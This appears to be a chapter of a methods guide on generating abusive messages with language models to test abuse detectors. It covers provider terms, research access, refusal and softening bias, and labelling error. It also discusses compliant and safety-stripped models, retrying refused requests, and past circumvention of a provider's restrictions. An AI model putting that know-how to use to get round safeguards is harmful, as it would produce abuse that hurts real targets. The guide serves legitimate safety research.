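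The university team also runs its detector on the 50 pairs. The pairs that matter are those in which it catches one version and misses the other. If b is the number in which it catches only the targeted version, c the number in which it catches only the strict version, and n the number of pairs, the difference between the two detection rates is

d = (b − c) / n

and the approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is

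1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If b is 20 and c is 4, the detector's catch rate is 32 percentage points higher under the targeted set, plus or minus 17. If the helpline workers also rate most of the strict versions as mild, the strict limits have removed the severe abuse itself, and the team should not use them for this question.

A result near zero would be harder to interpret. If b and c were both 3, the estimated difference would be zero, but the margin would still be almost 10 points. The team could then say that the strict limits probably change the detection rate by less than 10 points, and would have to decide whether the platform needs a more precise estimate.

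## Choosing a model and getting permission to use it

For its pilot, the university team needs a model that will write the messages and whose terms allow the team to request them. It can use a hosted model under the provider's standard terms, a hosted model under a research programme, an open-weight model as its developer released it, or a model with little or no safety training. The choice affects both the risk and the detector's score, although trying models until one complies would be quickest.

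### Hosted models under standard terms

A hosted model needs no special hardware, is usually the most capable option, and leaves nothing dangerous on the team's machines except the messages, but the provider may not permit this research. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its services for threats, harassment, scams or grooming. They also forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing OpenAI's safeguards. An invented threat that nobody receives may not count as using the service "for" threats, but the policies don't make this clear. The only sentence that allows research is in the part about training other models, so it doesn't settle the question.

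Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its Claude models to bully, humiliate or harass people, and prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorisation. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic also says that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation, so a researcher who asks plainly and accepts a refusal runs less risk of violating the policy than one who tries to get around it. Hoffman and colleagues got around OpenAI's restrictions on their scam conversations. Doing so now would break an explicit OpenAI rule.

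Usage policies are stricter for studies that simulate children. Anthropic's ban on facilitating grooming includes "generating content designed to impersonate a minor". OpenAI bans grooming and underage sexual or violent role-play. The simulated teenager in An and colleagues' study could conflict with either policy, even though the study's aim was preventive education.

For other providers, the best guide is *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' terms as of November 2025. All five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) prohibited inciting violence or hatred, and all but xAI also named harmful content such as bullying. Google's rules were spread over several documents, and DeepSeek's were short and general. A short set of rules is not necessarily more permissive, because researchers have to guess how the company will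 interpret it. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their terms since the comparison, so a team should save a copy of the version in force when it starts.

The terms also limit what researchers may do with the text afterwards. Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone trains an AI model, including a detector, on Claude's outputs. OpenAI forbids using outputs to train models intended as substitutes for its own, which might include a new detector because OpenAI offers a moderation classifier. OpenAI's *Business terms* exempt classifiers that the customer does not distribute or sell to third parties, but a team's own agreement may differ. The university team only wants to test a detector, but it plans to give the platform the messages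 the detector missed, and the platform may want to retrain on them. OpenAI's restriction also covers outputs that somebody later supplies for training, so the team should settle whether the platform may retrain on the messages before generating any.

Both companies can suspend or close the account of a researcher who breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and any earlier violations among the factors the company considers, and describes an appeals process. It also says that staff may read content that automated systems flag. The team could easily overlook these additional readers of the threats in its ethics application. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company keep and review what customers send to certain designated models, even if it has otherwise agreed not to retain their data. Helpline workers' notes about real callers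 should therefore never go into a prompt.

Hosted models are also the hardest to study repeatedly. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that researchers often need a version that stays the same, while providers change or retire theirs. Researchers also struggle to tell whether the model itself declined, a separate filter caught the request, or the interface cut off the answer. A refusal rate reported for a model may therefore describe the whole service on a particular day.

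### What research programmes permit

Most research programmes offer free use of a model but not permission to go beyond its usage policies. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in credits for work on topics that include misuse. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* states that participants must still follow the usage policies and can appeal if the company suspends them by mistake. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar offer, normally also $1,000, for research on AI safety and alignment. It directs people who need an exemption to either an internal approval process, which an Anthropic employee must start, or a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws.

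| Route | Who qualifies | Does it relax the usage rules? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits | No |
| OpenAI's case-by-case approval | Partners that OpenAI selects | Yes, for the approved use |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | No |
| Anthropic's internal approval | People already working closely with an employee | Yes, if Anthropic approves |
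| Anthropic's model safety bug bounty | Jailbreak researchers whom the programme accepts | Yes, for tests within the programme |

A larger OpenAI programme offers researchers free access to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme opened in July to an initial 10,000 users at a limited number of universities. *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says the company does not train its models on participants' data by default. That helps with privacy, but OpenAI's usage policies apply to ChatGPT as they do to its other services.

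None of these routes suits the university team well. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the team does not need one. The verification programmes that Anthropic names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* describes contracts with government customers. The team's best chance is probably to ask OpenAI for a case-by-case exception. OpenAI considers the applicant, the proposed use and the safeguards, so the team's limits on usable detail and its ethics approval would help. The team should get the answer in writing, including the models, accounts and dates it covers.

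Until a research group has permission, it should be careful with shared accounts. Anthropic advises research groups to use a single account for all their members, and acts when the rate of violations in an organisation's prompts exceeds a threshold. Colleagues on unrelated projects could therefore lose access because of a few hundred requests to generate threats. Opening extra accounts to avoid detection is also a violation.

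### The proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer independent testers two safe harbours. The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to protect, or keep that decision and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Only a government can grant a safe harbour for illegal content.

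Longpre and colleagues argued that companies had suspended good-faith researchers without warning, and that fear of suspension pushed others towards less sensitive topics. They also had the impression that knowing employees at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. They drew on informal discussions with each other and their colleagues, so they can't show how common these problems were. Anthropic's internal approval route starts with an employee, so it favours people with connections.

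More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour for AI research. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to generative AI. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

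There has been some progress since. Companies that sign *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions. These evaluators study systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, and the companies publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt. Customers that do so promise not to sue good-faith testers and exempt them from terms that would interfere with their work.

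Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that the US Department of Justice's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The same article describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control of outside testing.

Company lawyers are one obstacle. Klyman and colleagues report that many are averse to the risk, and that several companies said they would not change their practices until a government compelled them. Critics also worry that more testing will create more danger. It can, because a study can leave behind working prompts and sorted collections of abuse that did not exist before. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they reply that testing adds no risk because adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Their better reply is that a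 safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules, although somebody still has to check who those people are, as with immunity for CSAM testing.

Even if every provider adopted a safe harbour, the university team might not benefit. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers researchers who look for flaws in the adopting company's own AI system and report them to that company. The team is testing a platform's detector and using the language model only to write the test messages. Researchers who generate abuse to train a classifier or simulate a forum are in the same position. The addendum that Davidson and colleagues propose would be more useful to all of them, because it would permit a kind of research regardless of whose system is being tested.

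### Open-weight models as released

A team using an open-weight model needs no account that a provider could suspend. Permission depends on the model's licence, the law and the ethics committee. Some licences forbid certain uses, so the team still has to read the terms. If the team runs the model on its own machines, no prompt or message leaves the university. The team can also keep the exact model file and repeat the work years later. Keeping the file adds little danger because anyone can download it.

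Open-weight models differ greatly in what they will write. *ToxiLab* (2024) asked several of them for hate speech and for political texts aimed at public figures, and measured the share of usable results. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Usable political texts | Usable hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | At least 85% | At least 85% |
| Vicuna 13B | At least 70% | At least 85% |
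| Llama 13B | At least 85% | At most 10% |
| Llama 7B | At least 65% | At most 10% |
| Falcon 7B | At least 60% | At most 30% |
| Bloom 7B | At least 60% | At most 10% |
| Gemma 7B | At least 50% | None (refused) |

The larger Llama model did as well as Mistral on political texts but almost completely failed on hate speech, so a trial on a mild topic would have been a poor guide to its performance on the harder one. Vicuna's developers built it on a Llama model, yet it was among the most compliant models. That suggests later training affects compliance more than the base model does.

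Even the two models that complied often wrote repetitive or formulaic text, and their output was less varied and subtle than that of GPT-4, the hosted model that *ToxiLab* used as a baseline. This had a small effect on a simple hate speech detector, which had an F1 score of 0.608 when trained with Mistral's texts and 0.628 when trained with GPT-4's.

These models are now old, and newer evidence gives a different ranking. In the *PersonaHate* data, Llama 3.1 answered almost every request. Many of those requests were for favourable views, so the result isn't directly comparable with *ToxiLab*'s, but Llama 2's behaviour is not a good reason to reject a newer Llama. Open weights don't guarantee compliance, since GPT-OSS wrote no hateful texts for Becker and colleagues. A team has to test the exact version it plans to use on the kind of request it plans to send.

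### Models with little or no safety training

Some models will write almost anything, including base models and altered versions of ordinary models that other people have published. They offer the same privacy and reproducibility as any open-weight model.

A model that doesn't refuse to write harmful text won't necessarily write it realistically, as the Voat simulation showed with an uncensored model. A base model's output may read more like text from the web, but a base model continues a text instead of following instructions, so it is harder to get a message of a particular severity from it.

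*ToxiLab* also tested versions of Mistral that its researchers had adapted to write hate speech, violent text and sexual content. With the most heavily adapted version, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content and from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate speech. For self-harm, which the adaptation did not target, the score fell slightly, from 0.560 to 0.541. Adapting a model can help with one kind of material without helping with another. Versions adapted to hate speech alone did worse at hate speech than the unaltered model.

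Making an altered model is more dangerous than downloading one that other people already have, because it creates a new tool that a colleague could copy or misuse and that may write far worse things than the study needs. Under the EU code, companies may have to give external evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, but the company can run that version itself so that the evaluators never hold a copy. The code applies only to evaluations of systemic risk, but a similar arrangement would suit some academic studies of abuse.

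For most detector studies, an altered model should be the last resort.

### Why the most willing model is a biased choice

A team that tries several models and keeps whichever complies may bias its results, even if it makes the choice for practical reasons. Models that comply may be smaller or older, and their style may differ from that of real abusers, as the heavy swearing of Grok's simulated bullies suggests. If these models also tend to use blunter wording, the detector will get easier messages than another model would have produced.

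Suppose the team sends 400 severe requests to each of two models. Model A gives 360 usable messages, and the detector catches 342 of them (95%). Model B gives only 120, and the detector catches 72 (60%). A team that kept only Model A would report 95%. Pooling all the messages gives 414 out of 480, or 86%, because Model A contributes three quarters of them. Giving the models equal weight produces 77.5%. None of these figures is the detection rate for real abusers, but the gap between 95% and 60% suggests that the result depends heavily on the source of the messages.

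Researchers should therefore use at least two model families, take equal numbers of usable messages from each, and report the scores separately. The families should have different origins. Llama and Vicuna would be a poor pair because they share a base and may share its tendencies. Even with different origins, agreement between two models is only modest evidence, since many models are trained on similar web text and human feedback. Comparing the models' messages with human writing, such as the 40 severe messages from the helpline workers, can show whether both models miss the same things.

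The team can add a second model without generating more harmful material by taking 193 of its 385 severe messages from one model and 192 from the other. The margin of error in the detection rate for each model's messages is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 5 for the whole set, and the team can detect a difference between the models of about 10 points or more. If the pilot suggests a smaller difference that would still matter to the platform, the team will need a larger sample.

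If the team gets written permission to use a hosted model, it should use that model and an open-weight model from a different developer. Otherwise, it can use two unrelated open-weight models. It should choose the exact versions before the main run and record the settings and all instructions. For an open-weight model, it should also keep the model file and its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For the hosted model, it should request a dated version, ask when the provider will retire it, and generate all the messages within a few days, since refusals can change over time. If the provider withdraws the model before the team finishes, the team should regenerate all of the hosted model's half of the sample with a new model. Otherwise, it could mistake the effect of changing models for a change in the detector's performance.

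## How refusals and softened answers distort results

Whichever models the university team chooses, they will refuse some of its requests. Suppose the team had kept to its original plan of 1,000 requests at each severity level, and the model refused 5% of the mild requests, 30% of the moderate ones and 80% of the severe ones. The team would have 950 mild, 700 moderate and 200 severe messages, so only 10.8% of the messages would be severe, instead of the third it requested.

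Having fewer messages is a minor problem compared with distorting the mix of severity levels. If the model had refused 38% of the requests at every level, the team would have lost about as many messages but kept the mix it wanted. Here the refusal rate depends on the requested severity, which the team recorded for every request, so it can correct the mix. Refusals may also depend on what a message would have said, which nobody can see. Messages lost this way are missing not at random and are much harder to correct for.

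Suppose the detector catches 60% of mild messages, 80% of moderate ones and 95% of severe ones. Its detection rate, or recall, would be 78.3% on the intended mix, the average of the three rates. On the messages the team actually has, it catches 1,320 of 1,850, or 71.4%.

| Level | Requests | Refused | Messages | Caught | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
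| Mild | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 570 | 57% | 62% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 560 | 56% | 86% |
| Severe | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 190 | 19% | 99% |
| All | 3,000 | 1,150 | 1,850 | 1,320 | 44.0% | 82.3% |

A seven-point error could lead a platform to buy the wrong detector. A rival detector that catches 75% of messages at every level would score 75% on any mix, so it would beat the first detector in the team's results but lose to it on the mix the team meant to test.

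Whether refusals raise or lower a detector's score depends on which messages it detects well. If it does best on severe abuse, losing severe messages lowers its score. A detector that relies on swear words and misses cold, polite death threats could score higher because of the same refusals.

### Reweighting and worst-case bounds

The usual correction is to calculate the detection rate at each level and average the rates in the intended proportions:

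(60% + 80% + 95%) / 3 = 78.3%

This gives each message a weight of 1 / (1 − refusal rate), so a mild message counts as 1.05 messages and a severe one as 5. The team's rule of collecting 385 usable messages per level has the same effect, because it fixes the mix in advance. At a refusal rate of 80%, collecting 385 severe messages would take about 1,925 requests.

Both methods assume that, within a level, the detector would have caught the missing messages as often as it caught the ones the team received. That is hard to believe when four fifths of the severe messages are missing. The model may have written the crude insults but refused the threats that mention where a woman's children go to school, and a detector may well miss those threats because they contain no swear words. If the detector would have caught only half of the 800 missing severe messages, its true rate is 59% at that level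 and 66.3% overall. Reweighting would then have moved the estimate further from the true rate, from 71.4% to 78.3%.

The team can avoid the assumption by calculating worst-case bounds. It first counts every missing message as one the detector would have missed, then as one it would have caught:

lowest rate = caught / requests = 1,320 / 3,000 = 44.0%

highest rate = (caught + refused) / requests = 2,470 / 3,000 = 82.3%

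The ordinary margin of error for the reweighted figure is less than 2 points either way because it covers only chance variation among the messages the team has. Reporting 78.3% with that margin would make the result seem far more certain than it is, given a range of 38 points.

Most of that range comes from the severe level, so extra work helps most there. The team could pick 40 of the refused severe requests at random and ask its helpline workers to write those messages. If the detector catches 30 of the 40, the best estimate for the severe level is 79%, and the overall estimate is 73%, give or take about 4 points. This still assumes that the few missing mild and moderate messages resemble the others. Survey researchers do something similar when they telephone a sample of people who ignored a questionnaire.

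### Refusals that depend on the target and the date

Refusals can depend on which group a request targets as well as on its severity. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for toxic text to 41 groups, changing only the target group, and sent them to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1. Among religions, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, requests targeting Americans, Canadians and French people consistently had some of the lowest refusal rates, while those targeting Mexicans had one of the three highest in every model. Gemini and Llama also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

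A team that sends equal numbers of requests about each group will therefore receive unequal numbers of texts. If it uses them to train a detector, the training data may contain the fewest examples of abuse against the groups for which the models refuse most often. Reweighting by group helps, but it requires the same assumption as reweighting by severity. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure the severity of the texts, so the models may also have written milder abuse about some groups than others.

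When a request combined an identity that had a high refusal rate with one that had a low rate, the models generally refused about as often as they did for the high-rate identity alone. A team that studies abuse of Canadian transgender women therefore can't assume that the refusal rate for Canadians will apply.

Refusal rates also change over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that prompts models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, and GPT-5's rate for articles on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in early September, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

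Each topic has only about ten articles, and the rise for abortion came from two of them. A change that small could be due to chance, since a model may refuse a request one day and accept it the next. Dai and colleagues therefore sent GPT-4.1 four articles 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and never refused a control article about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article in the regular runs, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how a model handles requests near the limit of what it will accept.

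The reasons a model gives for refusing are also unreliable. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, yet the model repeated hundreds of articles that were longer than one it had called too long. A team that excluded "technical" refusals such as these from its count could be excluding refusals caused by sensitive topics.

If the university team generated its mild messages in one week and its severe ones in the next, it could mistake a change in the service for an effect of severity. It should generate messages for the different levels and groups in random order, and repeat a small fixed set of requests each day. If the refusal rate for that set jumps, the service has probably changed.

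### How refusals changed a hate speech benchmark

In September 2026, Becker and colleagues published a replication of HateBench that shows how refusals can change a dataset. They labelled 5,571 of the 16,524 outputs as refusals and discarded them, as the original study had done with its own refusals. The six models that appear in both studies each produced 1,836 outputs per study.

| Model | Hateful texts, original | Hateful texts, replication | Refusals, original | Refusals, replication |
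|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 355 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| All six | 3,632 | 3,801 | 3,198 | 2,524 |

The total number of hateful texts hardly changed, so the size of the new collection did not reveal that the share from OpenAI's two models had fallen from 38% to 12%. Older open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters produced nearly all the rest.

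The change matters because detectors score differently on different models' writing. On the original collection, OpenAI's newer moderation model had an F1 score of 0.941 for GPT-3.5's texts and 0.658 for GPT-4's. Part of that gap may arise because F1 tends to fall when hateful texts are rarer. They made up 72% of GPT-3.5's usable texts and 30% of GPT-4's. Still, the new collection can't show how well a detector handles hate speech from GPT-4, because it contains none.

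The figures don't prove that OpenAI made a particular model stricter, because the replication used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from early 2024 and the original study may have used others. The results for the four open-weight models are harder to explain. Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the original study, and a downloaded model doesn't change over time, yet OPT's refusals fell from 703 to 24. The two studies probably differed in how they ran the models or labelled the outputs, but Becker and colleagues could not find out which because the original team had not published the outputs it counted as refusals.

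### When the labels are wrong

Labelling could explain much of the change for OPT. People labelled the original collection, while an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, labelled the new one. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 86.4% of the original collection, and about as often on the 900 new texts that the researchers checked, 100 from each model. For OPT, its labels differed from the researchers' on 36 of the 100 texts, mostly because it labelled harmless texts as hateful. At that rate, such errors alone could account for most of the rise from 310 hateful texts to 742.

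Across the whole collection, the judge erred mostly in the same direction. Among the 900 texts, it labelled 58 harmless ones as hateful and 19 hateful ones as harmless. If the rest of the collection is similar, about 1,000 of the 5,054 texts labelled hateful are harmless. A good detector would label those texts harmless, and the benchmark would count each one as a miss.

With GPT-4, the judge made a different mistake: it labelled refusals as harmless texts. This accounted for all of its disagreements with the researchers, which covered 17% of the sample, and suggests that about 300 of GPT-4's 699 "harmless" texts are refusals. Detectors usually don't flag polite refusals, so including these texts makes the test easier.

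The judge's uneven accuracy across target groups can also distort comparisons between them. Its F1 score was 0.761 for texts about Black people and 0.915 for texts about men, so if a detector seems to do worse on abuse of Black people, some of the difference may come from the labels. The labels may also inflate the scores of a detector related to the judge. OpenAI's moderation model did best on every measure on the new collection, and Becker and colleagues think this is probably because the judge was also an OpenAI model.

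A high overall score can hide the errors that matter most. Khorramrouz and Levy also used language models to sort replies into refusals, full compliance and partial refusals, which comply but add a disclaimer or an objection. The average F1 score was 92.5%, but most replies were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The scores for full compliance and partial refusal were only 53.5% and 55.9%. Researchers who want to know how often a model hedges would need people to read those replies.

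Safety training may affect how a model labels text as well as what it writes. In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) had four models classify posts about the Russia–Ukraine war from the Chinese platform Weibo. Experts judged most of the posts pro-Russian, but all four models labelled the majority neutral. Llama 2 labelled the most posts neutral, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, and the models ranked in the same order for how many requests for stereotypes they had refused in an earlier study.

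This is weak evidence that safety training caused the neutral labels. Four models would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, and the differences in their labeling were small, even though Falcon was far more likely than Llama to write offensive text. The experts also worked from an earlier model's labels, correcting them rather than labeling the posts blind. The models may instead have missed the political meaning of a post that reads like a news item.

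The judge in the HateBench replication overestimated hate, while the models that labelled the Weibo posts underestimated partisanship. A team therefore can't assume that an LLM judge errs in a particular direction and adjust for it. The team has to compare the judge with human readers on its own material, separately for each severity level and target group.

### Softening without refusal

Refusals are easier to detect than softened answers because they leave gaps that a team can count. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences from the web three times each. Many of the sentences contained slurs or obscenities, and the request did not mention tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Ten linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing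 which were which. On average, the paraphrases were 0.87 levels milder than the originals for derogatory sentences and 1.7 levels milder for taboo sentences.

Some of this shift comes from the scale itself. A sentence in the top category can only stay there or move down, so any inconsistency in the ratings looks like softening. Polite sentences likewise seemed to become slightly ruder, by 0.16 of a level. But a shift of 1.7 levels on a four-level scale is too large for this effect alone to explain. The refusal rate was only 0.3%, so a team that checked nothing else would have missed the softening.

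Softening can also make text sound more aggressive. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play 800 fictional characters, split equally between moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude's version was ruder but less manipulative. If a model does the same with abusive messages, a detector that recognises insults will score too well on them, because they lack the manipulation it would have missed.

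Language models scored the performances. They listed every departure from a character's traits and gave each one between 1 and 5 penalty points. The final score was

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

where D is the total number of penalty points, Dₘ is the largest single penalty and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came where characters start to put their own interests first, which suggests that models have trouble with selfishness as well as cruelty.

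The scoring formula adds a bonus for each turn, to make up for the extra chances of error in a long conversation. A character with one 3-point fault scores 3.8 after four turns and 4.7 after ten. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, about the same as the bonus for four turns. If the villains spoke less than the paragons, part of the gap comes from length rather than morality.

Yi and colleagues attribute the lost points to safety training, because models lost more on average for negative traits than for positive ones. But the pattern is uneven. Among the villains, loyal characters lost more points (3.74) than deceitful ones (3.54), although only 23 were loyal. Yi and colleagues report no human check of the scores, and the scoring models have had safety training of their own, so they may not be good judges of a convincing liar.

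Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the cause in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. All five open-weight models they tested scored lower when playing immoral characters, and human raters saw the same trend. In one model, the gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points after a later stage of alignment training, which includes safety training.

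That increase alone could mislead, because the average score also rose for immoral characters, though by less than for moral ones. Faithfulness to the character is a clearer sign, since it hardly changed for moral characters (15.88 before and 16.67 after) but fell from 13.44 to 7.01 for immoral ones. This training probably makes villains less convincing, but it can't be the whole explanation because there was already a gap before it.

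Neither study of villains covers the leading models of late 2026, but some evidence suggests that newer models still make undisclosed changes to text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning, and all nine shifted the opinions in the posts. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts about feminism more favourable to it on average. A shift in opinion is different from a change in severity, so a team that uses a new model to write abuse still has to test it for softening.

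### What to log and how to detect softening

The university team should keep a record of every request, whether or not it produced a message.

| What to record | What it helps the team find |
|---|---|
| Severity level, target group and scenario of each request | Which kinds of message are missing |
| The full reply, including refusals, disclaimers and error codes | Replies that a judge or a keyword search mislabelled |
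| Date, time, settings and exact model version | Changes in the service during the study |
| Number of attempts | Messages that exist only because the team kept asking |
| Requested severity and rated severity, in separate columns | Softening |
| Who or what assigned each label | Differences between the judge and human readers |

Researchers can easily overlook how retries change the refusal rate. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts will produce at least one message 67% of the time. A team that recorded only the final result would report a refusal rate of 33%. The messages obtained by retrying might also be milder than the ones the model kept refusing to write, and the provider might think the team was trying to get around its safeguards. The simplest policy is to make one attempt per request and count the refusals.

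A list of phrases such as "I can't help with that" will catch many refusals, but it goes out of date. Dai and colleagues needed an almost entirely new one when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. They also found replies that no such list would catch, in which a model agreed to repeat a text and then cut it short or replaced part of it. Researchers should therefore read a random sample of the replies the software counted as compliant.

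To detect softening, the team can give readers 100 messages from each level, unlabeled and in random order, and ask them to rate the severity of each. It should write down beforehand what counts as a failure. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models stick to assigned roles, sets such criteria for a fantasy villain, who must stay threatening and may not become friendly, helpful or sympathetic. For the university team, a severe message might have to contain a threat that a reasonable recipient would take seriously.

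Suppose the readers give these ratings:

| Requested level | Rated mild | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 30 | 64 | 6 |
| Severe | 8 | 42 | 50 |

If the readers were merely inconsistent, about as many messages would move up a level as down. Here 42 messages requested as severe came out as moderate, while only 6 went the other way. Bowker's test, which Ferrara and colleagues also used, checks whether such differences are larger than chance would produce. For each pair of levels, it squares the difference between the two opposite cells, divides by their sum, and adds up the results:

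(10 − 30)² / 40 + (0 − 8)² / 8 + (6 − 42)² / 48 = 10 + 8 + 27 = 45

With three levels, chance alone would give a total above 7.8 only about one time in 20, so a total of 45 is strong evidence of a shift.

The test results could mean either that the model softened the messages or that the readers have a higher threshold for "severe" than the team does. To find out which, the team can mix in the 40 severe messages from its helpline workers. If the readers rate nearly all of those as severe, the model probably softened its messages. If they rate many of those as less severe too, the team needs clearer definitions before it can attribute the low ratings to the model.

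An LLM judge could do the rating more cheaply, but the choice of judge can change the result. When Ferrara and colleagues had six small open-weight models rate the same sentences as the linguists, the estimated softening of taboo sentences ranged from 0.6 to 2.33 levels, so a study using only one judge could have found the problem minor or severe depending on which model it chose.

The team should report the detector's results by rated severity and state how many requests it took to get the messages. In this example, the readers rated only half of the messages in the severe group as severe. The model also refused 80% of the severe requests, so 1,000 requests yield about 100 severe messages, and reaching 385 would take about 3,850 requests. The team should ask the helpline workers to write more of the messages themselves long before making that many requests.

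## Generated abuse as training and test data for detectors

After the university team shares the messages the detector missed, the platform will probably want to retrain the detector on them. Retraining will almost certainly help it catch more messages like these, but the platform also needs to know whether it will catch more of the abuse that real people send.

### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them meant to be toxic and half harmless. They wanted to stop detectors from flagging harmless statements merely for mentioning a minority, which often happened because most such mentions in the detectors' training data were abusive. In one collection of social media posts, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. According to Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen*, a plain-language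 account of the project, the abusive examples in such collections also tend to be either too easy to detect, because they contain slurs, or too hard, because they rely on a hate community's private jokes.

For each group, the researchers collected a set of harmless sentences and a set of subtly hateful ones. They showed GPT-3 several sentences from one set, and it wrote another in the same style. Fewer than 2% of the generated sentences contained slurs or swearing. For about 14,000 of these sentences, the researchers also used an existing detector to steer GPT-3 towards wording that the detector would misjudge.

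They then trained a model called HateBERT further on the statements. The table shows its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, on four tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate (human-written) | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| ToxiGen's own test (written by GPT-3) | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The detector improved at least twice as much on GPT-3's writing as on human writing. This is partly because ToxiGen's test includes statements designed to fool detectors, which lowered the detector's starting score on that test. Even so, anyone who had tested only on generated text would have expected the detector to be nearly perfect.

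The improvement is more impressive because the training labels were unreliable. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement according to its prompt. When people checked a sample, they found that only 67.7% of the toxic prompts had produced toxic text. The figure was 40.3% when the researchers steered the wording. However, the researchers compared the detector only with its earlier version. They did not train another copy on the same amount of human-written text, so we can't tell whether real posts would have helped more.

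### The usual pipeline

Most later studies follow much the same steps:

1. Define what counts as abuse, with rules for borderline cases such as quotations and reclaimed slurs.
2. Write prompts that vary the target, the speaker and the situation, and include prompts for harmless text on the same subjects.
3. Generate the texts, preferably with several models.
4. Filter out refusals, duplicates and fragments.
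5. Label what the model wrote, instead of assuming that it wrote what the prompt requested.
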